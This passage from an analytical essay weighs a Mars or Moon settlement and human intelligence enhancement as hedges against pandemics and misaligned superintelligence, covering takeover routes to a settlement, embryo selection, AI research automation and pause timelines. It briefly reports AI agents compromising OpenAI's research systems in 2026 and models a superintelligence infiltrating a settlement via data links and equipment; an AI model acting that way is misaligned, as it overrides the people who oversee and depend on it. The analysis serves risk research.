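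With these numbers, the settlement is almost five times as valuable against pandemics as against AI, although Ord thinks AI is three times as dangerous. For AI, the result is most sensitive to f. Lowering f from 95 to 90 percent would help as much as doubling the chance that the settlement exists, while raising it to 99 percent would remove four-fifths of the benefit. For pandemics, f matters much less, since even a perfect quarantine would increase the benefit by less than half. Anyone who mainly fears pandemics should therefore concentrate on getting the settlement built.

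If s is the same for both dangers, it doesn't affect which one the settlement protects against better. The settlement protects better against AI than against pandemics only if f is below about 77 percent. Anyone who supports a settlement mainly as protection from superintelligence therefore has to argue that it would have roughly a one in four chance of surviving after everyone on Earth had died.

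This is difficult because the settlers have to block every route. Suppose the data link, the shipped equipment and the settlement's own AI each have a 50 percent chance of letting the superintelligence in, a later physical attack has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and the four are independent. The settlement's chance of surviving is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5 percent, so f is 97.5 percent. If the settlers cut the data link for good, f falls only to 95 percent. If they also secure the equipment and their own AI perfectly, f falls to 80 percent, which is the chance that the physical attack succeeds. It would fall much further only if the superintelligence were unable to attack or had no reason to.

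The formula treats s and f as separate, but some choices would raise both. Shipping more equipment and using more AI would help a settlement become self-sufficient sooner, but would also give a superintelligence more ways to reach it. If this raised s from 5 to 10 percent and f from 95 to 97.5 percent, the benefit would not change.

### AI disasters that might stay on Earth

Distance would help protect a Mars settlement from some AI disasters that don't involve a surviving superintelligence. One is Garrett's example of automated weapons escalating a conflict into a nuclear war, as long as nobody had aimed missiles at Mars. Another is an engineered virus. Garrett lists this among the ways a superintelligence could kill its makers, but a much weaker system, or a person using one, might manage it too. Designing and spreading a virus takes less ability than organising an attack on another planet.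 If the attacker could not also reach Mars, the six-month journey would protect the settlers as it would in any other pandemic.

A misaligned AI might also kill people before it could do without them. Today's systems depend on human workers to run power stations, replace broken parts and make chips. An AI that destroyed its workforce too early would lose its electricity within weeks or months, unless it had enough robots or satellites to take over. An AI could also damage itself while trying to improve its own code. In either case, people on Mars would need to survive for only a limited time before the threat disappeared.

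These lesser disasters could account for most of a settlement's value against AI, even if they are much less likely. Suppose that 1 of Ord's 10 percentage points for AI consists of disasters like these, and that the settlement would fall in 40 percent of them. With s at 5 percent, the settlement lowers the risk of extinction from them by 0.03 percentage points. It lowers the risk from the other 9 points, with f at 95 percent, by only about 0.023 percentage points.

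## Would smarter people make the danger smaller or larger?

People with enhanced intelligence might prevent the launch of a misaligned superintelligence, or they might hasten it. The blogger tsvibt, who expects enhancement to lower existential risk, wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to collect every plausible reason why enhancement might raise it. tsvibt does not believe all of them but says some give real pause.

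The list is based on the assumptions that advanced AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first, and that alignment is extremely hard. On those assumptions, anything that teaches people how to build such an AI is harmful because they would build it sooner. Enhancement would speed up almost all intellectual work, so its effect on the danger depends on which work it speeds up most.

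### Ideas and data centres

tsvibt places AI research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and applies far more money, chips and electricity to them. Blue research looks for new ideas, and people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation. At any given moment, a Red project is the most likely to set off a runaway improvement in AI. Over decades, Blue research does more to determine when that becomes possible.

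Extra intelligence would probably speed up Blue research more, because a shortage of good ideas holds it back. Extra intelligence would not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. The table uses invented numbers for three projects that start at the same time, and assumes that enhancement doubles the speed of thinking but changes nothing else.

| Project | Years of thinking | Years of other work | Total without enhancement | Total with enhancement |
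|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI from new ideas (Blue) | 10 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Dangerous AI from scaling up (Red) | 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| A law that stops both | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

Without enhancement, the law arrives before either machine, but with enhancement it arrives a year and a half after the Blue machine, though still before the Red one.

Smarter people would help regulation only a little because it doesn't lack ideas. According to tsvibt, people already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it to millions of voters and officials takes a lot of work. The officials then need time to absorb the argument and negotiate with each other, and most people now alive would never receive much enhancement. AI researchers might become so much faster than regulators that the rules stopped working, as has happened with rules against tax evasion and film piracy.

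Blue research could also undermine the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its heat and electricity use, but they cannot easily find a few people doing theoretical work. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that may be used to train an AI, and a dangerous system would need a thousand times the limit. If better methods halve that requirement every year, the system fits under the limit after ten years. If enhanced researchers work twice as fast, it fits after five. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or forbid some kinds of theoretical research, and such a ban would be much harder to enforce.

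Red research would also gain, though less directly. It offers high salaries and status, and it has grown quickly despite warnings about AI. Enhanced children would grow up hearing about both the warnings and the salaries, and companies would compete to hire them. AI developers might also hurry for fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them. Governments might speed up AI development too if a rival country was enhancing its citizens and not sharing the method.

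These arguments offer an answer to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Today's level of intelligence may be safer than a higher one because laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are. This is a better argument against a sudden change than against a slow one, which institutions could adapt to. It also depends on institutions coping now, which is hard to believe for someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

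### Why alignment may gain less

In McAleese's model, enhancement helps against superintelligence mainly if it speeds up alignment more than AI development. tsvibt gives several reasons to fear that it would speed up AI development more. AI developers can run many experiments and quickly see what works. One team's training method can improve another team's model, so thousands of people can usefully work at once. Developers also benefit from better chips, algorithms and neuroscience, which are more likely to help someone build a mind than a safe one.

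Alignment researchers have less to work with if the most important problems appear only in machines that nobody has built. Many of their advances explain why an approach will fail. The blogger compares this to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians proved that whole families of strategies could not settle it. Newcomers who didn't learn those results were likely to repeat a hopeless attempt, so adding people helped less than it would in a field where they could divide up the work.

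If this is right, many fairly clever people would help AI development, while alignment would benefit mostly from a few extremely clever ones. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, none of which a higher IQ guarantees.

But even a modest enhancement would produce many more extremely clever people. If IQ follows the usual bell curve and everyone gained 15 points, the share of people above 130 would rise sevenfold, from 2.3 to 15.9 percent, and the share above 160 about fortyfold, from roughly 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 740. So enhancing everyone could still favour alignment, as long as the extra geniuses chose to work on it.

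tsvibt also considers the possibility that alignment speeds up just as much as AI development and still loses. A safe superintelligence takes more ideas than a dangerous one, so unless people hold back, the dangerous one comes first at any speed and enhancement only brings it closer.

### Power without better morals

Another worry is what smarter people would want. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of others if they could. If only 10,000 people know how, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them would do it. If science advances until 10 million people know how, about ten of them would do it.

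The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this kind of argument in 2008. They concluded that faster scientific progress is in one respect harmful, and that cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until people also become morally better. They therefore wanted research into genetic and other biological ways to improve people morally, such as by strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. Their book *Unfit for the Future* develops the idea. As Sotala (2012) summarizes it in *Book review*, human morality evolved for cooperation in small groups, but dealing with weapons of mass destruction and climate change requires sacrifices on behalf of the whole world. An international halt to AI development would require the same kind of sacrifice, since each country would give up an advantage partly to protect strangers. Smarter people with the same loyalties might just find better ways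 to keep that advantage.

Their argument relies on the claim that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. The philosopher John Harris called this "totally implausible" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. In 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved nearly 300 people in moments. Vaccination has saved enormous numbers of lives.

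Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that a rescuer has to be in the right place when a threat appears. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They also pointed out that destroying all life prevents all the good that would have followed, whereas stopping one catastrophe does not rule out another.

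tsvibt uses nearly the same premise to defend enhancement: causing havoc takes fewer ideas than doing good, so extra ideas help good projects more. Both conclusions can be right in different cases. Where people can already do the worst, as with nuclear weapons, extra intelligence has little harm left to add and may help with prevention. Where the worst still requires ideas that nobody has had, extra intelligence may supply those ideas first. Superintelligence is probably a case of the second kind.

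Harris raised another problem that matters more for AI, which is that moral enhancement does little to stop someone who causes a disaster by mistake. The astronomer Martin Rees had already warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one could be too many. The people most likely to build a misaligned superintelligence would probably mean well and believe it was safe, and a more altruistic engineer could make the same mistake. Making people more cautious might help more than making them kinder.

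Even to protect against malice, moral enhancement would have to reach almost everyone. If it cured nine of the ten dangerous people in the earlier example, one would still be left. Harris concluded that people should not delay cognitive enhancement, because delay causes deaths every day and greater knowledge is the best defence against most threats. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that a delay would hold up the science needed for moral enhancement.

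Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked for a delay. They wanted both cognitive and moral enhancement, and accepted that safe moral enhancement would need scientific progress and might take too long to develop. Unlike Harris, they thought greater intelligence would not be enough, because someone can learn that racism is based on a mistake and still react with hostility to foreigners, and people often fail to do what they know is right.

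Harris also feared that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and he thought freedom was at least as precious as life. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. Using such a machine as protection from superintelligence would be circular, because a machine with that much power over everyone would itself have to be aligned.

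### Enhancement research that leads to machines

Engineers could learn how to build a superintelligence from some methods of enhancing people. In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another, because engineers need the second to build the first or because it is an obvious application or next step.

His main example was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Researchers would have to learn a great deal about how brains process information. Long before they could copy a whole person, they might know enough to build an AI that used some of the brain's methods without having human values. Similarly, engineers who studied birds learned enough about wings to build aeroplanes but have never built a bird. Someone who funded emulation because they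 thought a copied human would be safer than an AI might therefore get the AI first.

Even if emulation came first, people or their copies could still build a more capable AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. The first would be worthwhile only if it made the second much safer, for example because copied researchers could work faster and study alignment for longer before anyone launched that AI.

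The more a brain-computer link contributes to someone's thinking, the closer its makers are to having an AI that can think by itself. If the computer chip does much of the extra thinking, engineers could probably run it without the brain. They would learn less about building minds from a link that only carried signals faster, but such a link would also do less for the user's intelligence.

Genetic methods have the weakest coupling. Researchers can find thousands of gene variants that slightly raise intelligence without knowing what any of them does in the brain, just as farmers bred faster horses without understanding muscles. The brains of children born this way would also develop at a normal human pace, and nobody could quickly make a million copies of them. But the children would need decades to grow up.

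### Whether an IQ of 200 would be enough

Critics also doubt that any enhanced person could control a superintelligence. They see no reason to expect a person with an IQ of 200 to control a machine with an IQ of 2,000 if a person with an IQ of 80 could not control someone with an IQ of 200.

The objection is less exact than its numbers suggest. IQ measures how rare a person's score is, with 15 points for each standard deviation from an average of 100. On the bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, which is roughly nine times as many people as are now alive, and a score of 2,000 does not measure anything. But the objection holds without the numbers, because a superintelligence would by definition be far better at planning than the people trying to restrain it.

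Supporters reply that the enhanced researchers would have to design a superintelligence whose goals matched what people want, so that nobody needed to restrain it. The programmers of Stockfish could not beat it at chess, but they never have to worry about whether it is trying to win. Their goal was easier to specify, though, because the rules of chess define winning exactly and no rules define what is good for people.

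The reply also assumes that the goal would last. A superintelligence might reinterpret its aims as it learned more, or change them by accident while rewriting itself. The designers would need to understand these changes well enough to be confident about a mind whose reasoning they could not follow. This is still easier than outwitting an enemy, because the designers would go first and could take their time. They could also learn from simpler machines, if the lessons carried over to a superintelligence.

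Enhanced people might instead decide not to build a superintelligence, which wouldn't require them to be as intelligent as one. Suppose an AI slightly smarter than any human wants only to make paperclips. It would like a much smarter ally, but it doesn't know how to make one that cares about paperclips. It would probably refuse to build the ally and try to stop anyone else from doing so. People could follow the same policy now, without enhancement. Greater intelligence would help only if it led more people to understand the reason for the policy or keep an agreement to follow it.

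### What experiments on cooperation found

A halt would require rivals to cooperate when each could gain by cheating, a problem economists study with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players earn 48 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other earns 12. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same pair keeps playing, a defector gains 2 points now but loses 23 in every later round if the other player stops cooperating.

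*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. This doesn't show that intelligence caused the difference, because universities differ in other ways.

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested the effect more directly in experiments with 792 people. Students took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play with others who had similar scores, without knowing how the groups had been formed. After each round, a pair had a 75 percent chance of playing again. High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first, but by the end the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the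 time and the low scorers about 40 percent.

The low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which suggests that they lost track of a strategy that was working, not simply that the high scorers were nicer. In games where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, the two groups kept to agreements equally well. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, both groups mostly defected, apart from one session of high scorers in which cooperation grew.

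The last result is a bad sign for a race to superintelligence. If the winner will dominate everyone else, the others may have no later round in which to punish cheating, much as in the games that were likely to end soon, where extra intelligence made little difference. The first result is more encouraging for the years before anyone wins, when governments negotiate repeatedly and can respond to each other's violations. Both results apply only loosely to governments, because the students played for about £20 each and could see exactly what their partners had done, whereas countries can hide an AI project.

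Enhancement would also create a population of mixed intelligence. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, which compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. Low scorers learned to cooperate faster when they played with high scorers, and average earnings were higher in the mixed groups. But the high scorers earned less than they did among themselves and became less willing to cooperate again after a partner had defected.

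The players in that experiment did not know each other's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that revealing them reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cleverer players trusted less able partners less. If people could tell who was enhanced, an enhanced minority might cooperate well among themselves and badly with everyone else. That could be dangerous even if they meant well, since a small, close group educated in the same way might share a mistaken confidence about AI while everyone else relied on them to notice mistakes.

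### What would show which effect is larger

The most useful evidence would be about what very intelligent people choose to work on. Suppose 10,000 people develop AI, 500 work on alignment, and enhancement adds 1,000 researchers like the existing ones. If the newcomers divide between the two fields as people do now, about 48 join alignment and each field grows by about 9.5 percent. If 100 join alignment, it grows by 20 percent and AI development grows by 9 percent. Alignment therefore grows faster than AI development if more than about 5 percent of the newcomers choose it. If tsvibt is right that alignment makes poorer use of extra people, the threshold is higher. It would be about 9 percent if each newcomer added half as much to alignment, relative to existing researchers, as to AI development.

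The commenter on tsvibt's article pointed out that few people with very high IQs work on reducing the risk from AI. But predicting the effect of enhancement also requires knowing how many of them work on building AI, and whether the smartest people are more likely than other smart people to choose alignment.

Surveys that ask AI researchers how dangerous they think AI is cannot by themselves show whether smarter people would make the danger smaller or larger. People who fear AI most may avoid the field, and those who work in it may have come to believe that their work is safe. A better study would follow a large group of gifted children into their careers, record what they believe about AI before they choose a job, and compare them with people of different ability. Researchers could also check whether the best people contribute a larger share of progress in alignment than in AI development,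 since a few geniuses would then help alignment more than AI development.

The 5 percent threshold also assumes that pay and laws stay as they are. If governments paid alignment researchers as well as AI companies pay their engineers, more of the newcomers might choose alignment. If a halt closed the large AI projects, some people who would have joined them would have to find other work. A few might continue in private as Blue researchers, and one successful group would be enough to end the halt.

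## Which would be ready first?

Neither measure can protect against superintelligence unless it is ready before superintelligence arrives, or people hold AI back until it is. Some forecasts now put superintelligence before 2030. On Musk's own schedule, a Martian city is at least twenty years away, and a child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen for intelligence will turn 25 in 2052.

### Dates for the Moon and Mars

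In February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX was shifting its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it could do in less than 10 years, while Mars would take more than 20. According to Fox Business' *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*, the difference comes from how often ships can leave. Ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two, while ships to Mars can leave only every 26 months and take six months to get there. Engineers could fly nearly eighty Moon missions between two Mars departures and correct their mistakes after each one.

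Musk still wanted to begin a Martian city in five to seven years (2031 to 2033). His dates deserve some scepticism. In January 2025 he called the Moon "a distraction" and was aiming to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026. By May 2026, according to DW's *Will SpaceX's IPO fund life on Mars — and a trillionaire?* (2026), SpaceX was planning the first uncrewed voyages by 2030, with people following a few years later. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon* notes that his schedules for electric vehicles and self-driving cars have also slipped repeatedly.

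A lunar city might be ready ten years sooner than one on Mars, but it would be a weaker hedge against both of the dangers that Musk used to argue for distance. He argued that the six-month trip to Mars would act as a quarantine against a pandemic, but the trip to the Moon takes two days, which is shorter than the incubation period of many diseases. A signal travels from Earth to the Moon and back in under three seconds, so a computer break-in that needs fifty exchanges would take about two minutes, compared with 7 to 33 hours for Mars.

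Starship made progress in November 2026 with its fifteenth full-scale flight, the second to reach orbit (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX’s Starship, after mishap, returns from orbit and is captured by launchpad*, 2026). The ship released 26 satellites and circled Earth 14 times. The mechanical arms of its launch tower caught it 22 hours after launch, the first time SpaceX had caught a ship returning from space. The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico after its engines cut out early. NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 at the earliest.

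SpaceX has harder things left to demonstrate. Starship burns most of its propellant getting into orbit, so it has to refuel there before it can go farther. CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* says the company must demonstrate this refueling, keep the propellant from boiling away in space, and fly many more times before anyone can call the rocket reliable enough for crews.

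### How many settlers are enough

The colony of a million people in Musk's pay award would need thousands of ships. If each ship carried 100 people or 100 tons of cargo, and the colony needed a million tons, which is less than Roytburg expects, it would take 20,000 flights. Mars comes within easy reach about nine times in twenty years, so about 2,200 ships would have to leave each time. If each ship needed ten more launches to fill its tanks, SpaceX would have to launch about thirty rockets a day for twenty years. It has launched fifteen Starships since 2023. Births on Mars would reduce the number of passengers but not the amount of cargo.

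A much smaller settlement might be enough. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars without further help from Earth. Two ships could carry them. His model compares the working time survival requires with the time the settlers have. Some work, such as raising food, grows with the population. Other work hardly grows, because one power plant or workshop can serve many people. A settlement is large enough when the settlers' spare hours cover this shared work.

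A simplified version shows why estimates can differ by a factor of ten thousand. If F is the number of hours of shared work per year, h the hours each person can work, and c the hours each person's own needs take up, the smallest population that can survive is

N = F / (h − c)

If each person can work 2,000 hours a year and spends 1,800 of them on their own needs, 200 are left for shared work. A settlement that requires 20,000 hours of shared work a year would then need 100 people, and one that requires 200 million hours would need a million.

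The required population depends mostly on what the settlers have to make for themselves. Salotti's settlers produce what they need to stay alive. A city that also made computer chips, modern medicines and the machines to make both would need whole industries, each with its own specialists. The required population is also sensitive to c, the hours that the settlers' own needs take. If c were 1,900 instead of 1,800, the required population would double.

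Accidents are a bigger problem for a small settlement than loss of genetic variety. A group of 110 people who pair at random loses about 0.45 percent of its genetic variety per generation, or 4.5 percent over ten generations, and settlers could bring frozen embryos to replace some of it. But if only two people can repair the air system, one fire that killed both could end the settlement.

Nobody has yet shown that a small group can live in a closed system. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves for two years into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona meant to supply all their air, water and food. The oxygen fell so low that managers outside had to pump more in, which nobody could have done for a settlement on Mars.

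If SpaceX kept to Musk's schedule, 110 people might be living on Mars by the late 2030s. No one would know whether they could survive without Earth until the supplies stopped, and an expedition that has a choice will not go without supplies for long.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only method of enhancement already on sale. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a company can read each embryo's DNA and add up thousands of tiny statistical effects into a polygenic score, which predicts how the future children would differ in some trait. The parents can then use the scores to choose an embryo. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics includes intelligence among its predictions. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents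 try to pick their babies' traits*, describes a second company, Herasight, that also scores embryos for IQ, and reports that experts are wary.

A short formula gives the expected gain over an embryo picked at random:

gain ≈ E(n) × r × 15/√2

E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by √2 because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between children of the same parents. With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.4, the gain is 1.54 × 0.4 × 15/√2, or about 6.5 points.

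| Embryos | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 18.6 |

The gain from embryo selection grows in proportion to the accuracy of the genetic score, but each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds about 4 IQ points if the score's correlation with IQ is 0.4, and few couples produce even ten.

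Most published estimates correspond to a cell in this table. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in a 2014 paper (announced in MIRI's *New Paper*, 2013) that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that the genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that scientists can predict all of them, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.7. Their figure is therefore an upper limit, not the gain from any existing test. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, put the limit for scores built from common variants at 9 points.

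The tests scientists had built looked much weaker. In 2019 Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and 3 from choosing among ten. By the time the genetics blog The Infinitesimal published its critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the estimate for ten had risen to about 6. For comparison, the essay notes that one person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

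Embryo selection depends on how well scores correlate with ability among siblings, but published figures often describe unrelated people. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a study of twins in England and Wales, notes that scores explain up to 11 percent of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33. Some of that comes from differences between families. If highly educated parents pass on certain variants and also fill the house with books, the score will predict their children's ability partly because it reflects the home they grew up in. That part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose among their own embryos, who will all grow up in the same home.

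To separate the two effects, the study compared 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins, who share a home and differ genetically by chance. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, differences between families significantly influence how well the scores predict cognitive and educational outcomes. If a quarter of the 0.33 correlation came from such differences, the correlation within families would be about 0.25, and the gain with ten embryos would fall from 5.4 points to 4.1.

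Nucleus announced a stronger score in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim of 14 points, which is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is more useful, and it is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The company tested the score on about 40,000 siblings and says it accounts for 19 percent of the variance between them, a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other.

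Part of the improvement comes from a correction for noise in the test. The volunteers took a short reasoning quiz, which measures ability imprecisely, so the raw correlation understates how well the score predicts ability itself. If the quiz had a reliability of 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.34 would become 0.44. The correction is standard, but the result depends on the reliability figure used.

A week before the launch, an advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could pick out the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded that clinics should not yet use such screening. Choosing the top-scoring embryo could still raise IQ by 7 points on average, even if that embryo often is not the one with the highest IQ.

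A gain of 6.5 IQ points would matter mainly at the extremes. Of a million children with an average IQ of 100, about 1,350 would score above 145. With the gain, about 5,100 would. But the first of these children, born in 2027, would not be experienced researchers until about 2052. Even a prodigy who started research at 18 would begin in 2045.

### Stronger methods

Supporters who hope for gains of 30 to 50 IQ points need more than one round of embryo selection. If the genetic predictor has a correlation of 0.4 with IQ, gaining 30 points in one round would require choosing the best of roughly a trillion embryos.

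Shulman and Bostrom thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could get around this limit. Technicians would choose the best of a batch of embryos, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with those from another chosen embryo, and choose again. A laboratory could then complete several generations of selection within a few years, without waiting for children to grow up. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but nobody has reported a human birth. Errors would also accumulate, because a genetic score that works for ordinary people may fail for combinations of variants that no living person has.

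Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos in which he had edited one gene, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. Raising intelligence would take many more edits. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each edit also had a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage, only about 22 percent of embryos would avoid it.

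Gene editing also requires better knowledge than selection, because it has to target the variants that actually affect intelligence. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can still predict it if it sits next to one that has an effect. Selection can use such a variant as a marker, but editing it would not change intelligence.

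Both methods produce babies, who would need time to grow up. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid that wait, but a gene editor would have to reach billions of cells inside the skull. Many of the variants that affect intelligence may also act while the brain is developing, in which case editing them in an adult would be too late.

Brain-computer links have the shortest lead time in theory, because surgeons implant them in adults. Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024, and people with paralysis have used such devices to move a cursor by thought, restoring an ability that other people already have. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

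Whole brain emulation is probably the furthest away. In 2024 a group of scientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. To turn a map into a working emulation, researchers would also need to know how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. If they succeeded, though, an emulation of an adult researcher could start work at once instead of taking 25 years to grow up.

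### How fast AI is moving

AI developers have started to publish evidence about how much of their own research they can automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has met, on time, the goal it set a year earlier of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the first children chosen with Nucleus's new score will still be infants.

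In a second report with the same main title, published in November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a model's training, but in only 35 percent of attempts to launch the training and 25 percent of attempts to write the code that serves a finished model to users.

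These numbers don't measure how fast AI as a whole is improving. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents still struggle with judgement and planning experiments, and that work they report as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. OpenAI also expects the parts of research that are hardest to automate, and the supply of computing power, to hold back the rest. If agents did half of every project instantly but people still had to do the other half, research would go only twice as fast.

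*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests judgement in AI research. An AI model chose experiments for eight open-ended problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent, and the comparison used the best human attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, needing less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. It cost $282 per attempt on average, against $9,123 for a human.

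This efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If the faster pace continues, in a year and a half a model would be about 150 times as efficient as the experts, compared with about 6 times at the older pace. The fast growth has lasted less than a year, so the forecast depends far more on which trend holds than on any model's exact score.

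Other results in the same study suggest slower progress. The quality of the final solution, regardless of how quickly the model reached it, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring rule, so that models had to work out what counted as success, efficiency fell by about half in a small test. None of the 540 model solutions they examined contained an invented component. They all adjusted or combined known ideas. This is weaker evidence of a gap between machines and people than it seems, because the human experts' solutions contained no inventions either.

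Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up AI research. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 percent. The researchers call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and assume, among other things, that abilities they did not measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. Even without the new trend, the simulation's median was mid-2030, well before Musk's date for a lunar city.

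### How long a pause would have to last

A pause would have to cover the time between when superintelligence would otherwise arrive and when the measure is ready. The table shows this gap in years for three possible arrival dates. MIRI's researchers would be moderately surprised if nobody had built a superintelligence by the last of these dates.

| Measure | Ready | Arrival in 2029 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2046 |
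|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon city, on Musk's schedule | 2036 | 7 | 1 | none |
| Mars city, on Musk's schedule | 2046 | 17 | 11 | none |
| Mars city, taking twice as long | 2066 | 37 | 31 | 20 |
| First selected children reach 25 | 2052 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| Those children have worked for ten years | 2062 | 33 | 27 | 16 |

The dates for a city are optimistic because they assume that it is self-sufficient as soon as it is built. The dates for enhancement assume that parents start now, in large numbers, with a method that gives only 5 to 7 points. Waiting for a stronger method would make those dates later.

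After its agents compromised its research systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. A pause of 23 years would be about 600 times as long, and every developer would have to join it. In August OpenAI placed further security limits on the model it called Astra. The computing power going to such models fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A pause on only some kinds of AI may therefore mostly shift progress to other kinds.

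Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A voluntary slowdown might last months or perhaps years, but nothing so far suggests it would last decades.

Stopping AI to wait for a Martian city would also be a poor use of the time. If the city were certain to exist and had a 5 percent chance of surviving a superintelligence that killed everyone on Earth, it would lower the risk from AI, which Ord puts at 10 percent, by half a percentage point. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment work lowers the risk by one point. Even if that guess is ten times too high, 17 years of the work would lower the risk by 1.7 points, more than three times as much as the city would. The city would protect against pandemics whenever it was ready, so that benefit doesn't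 require a pause.

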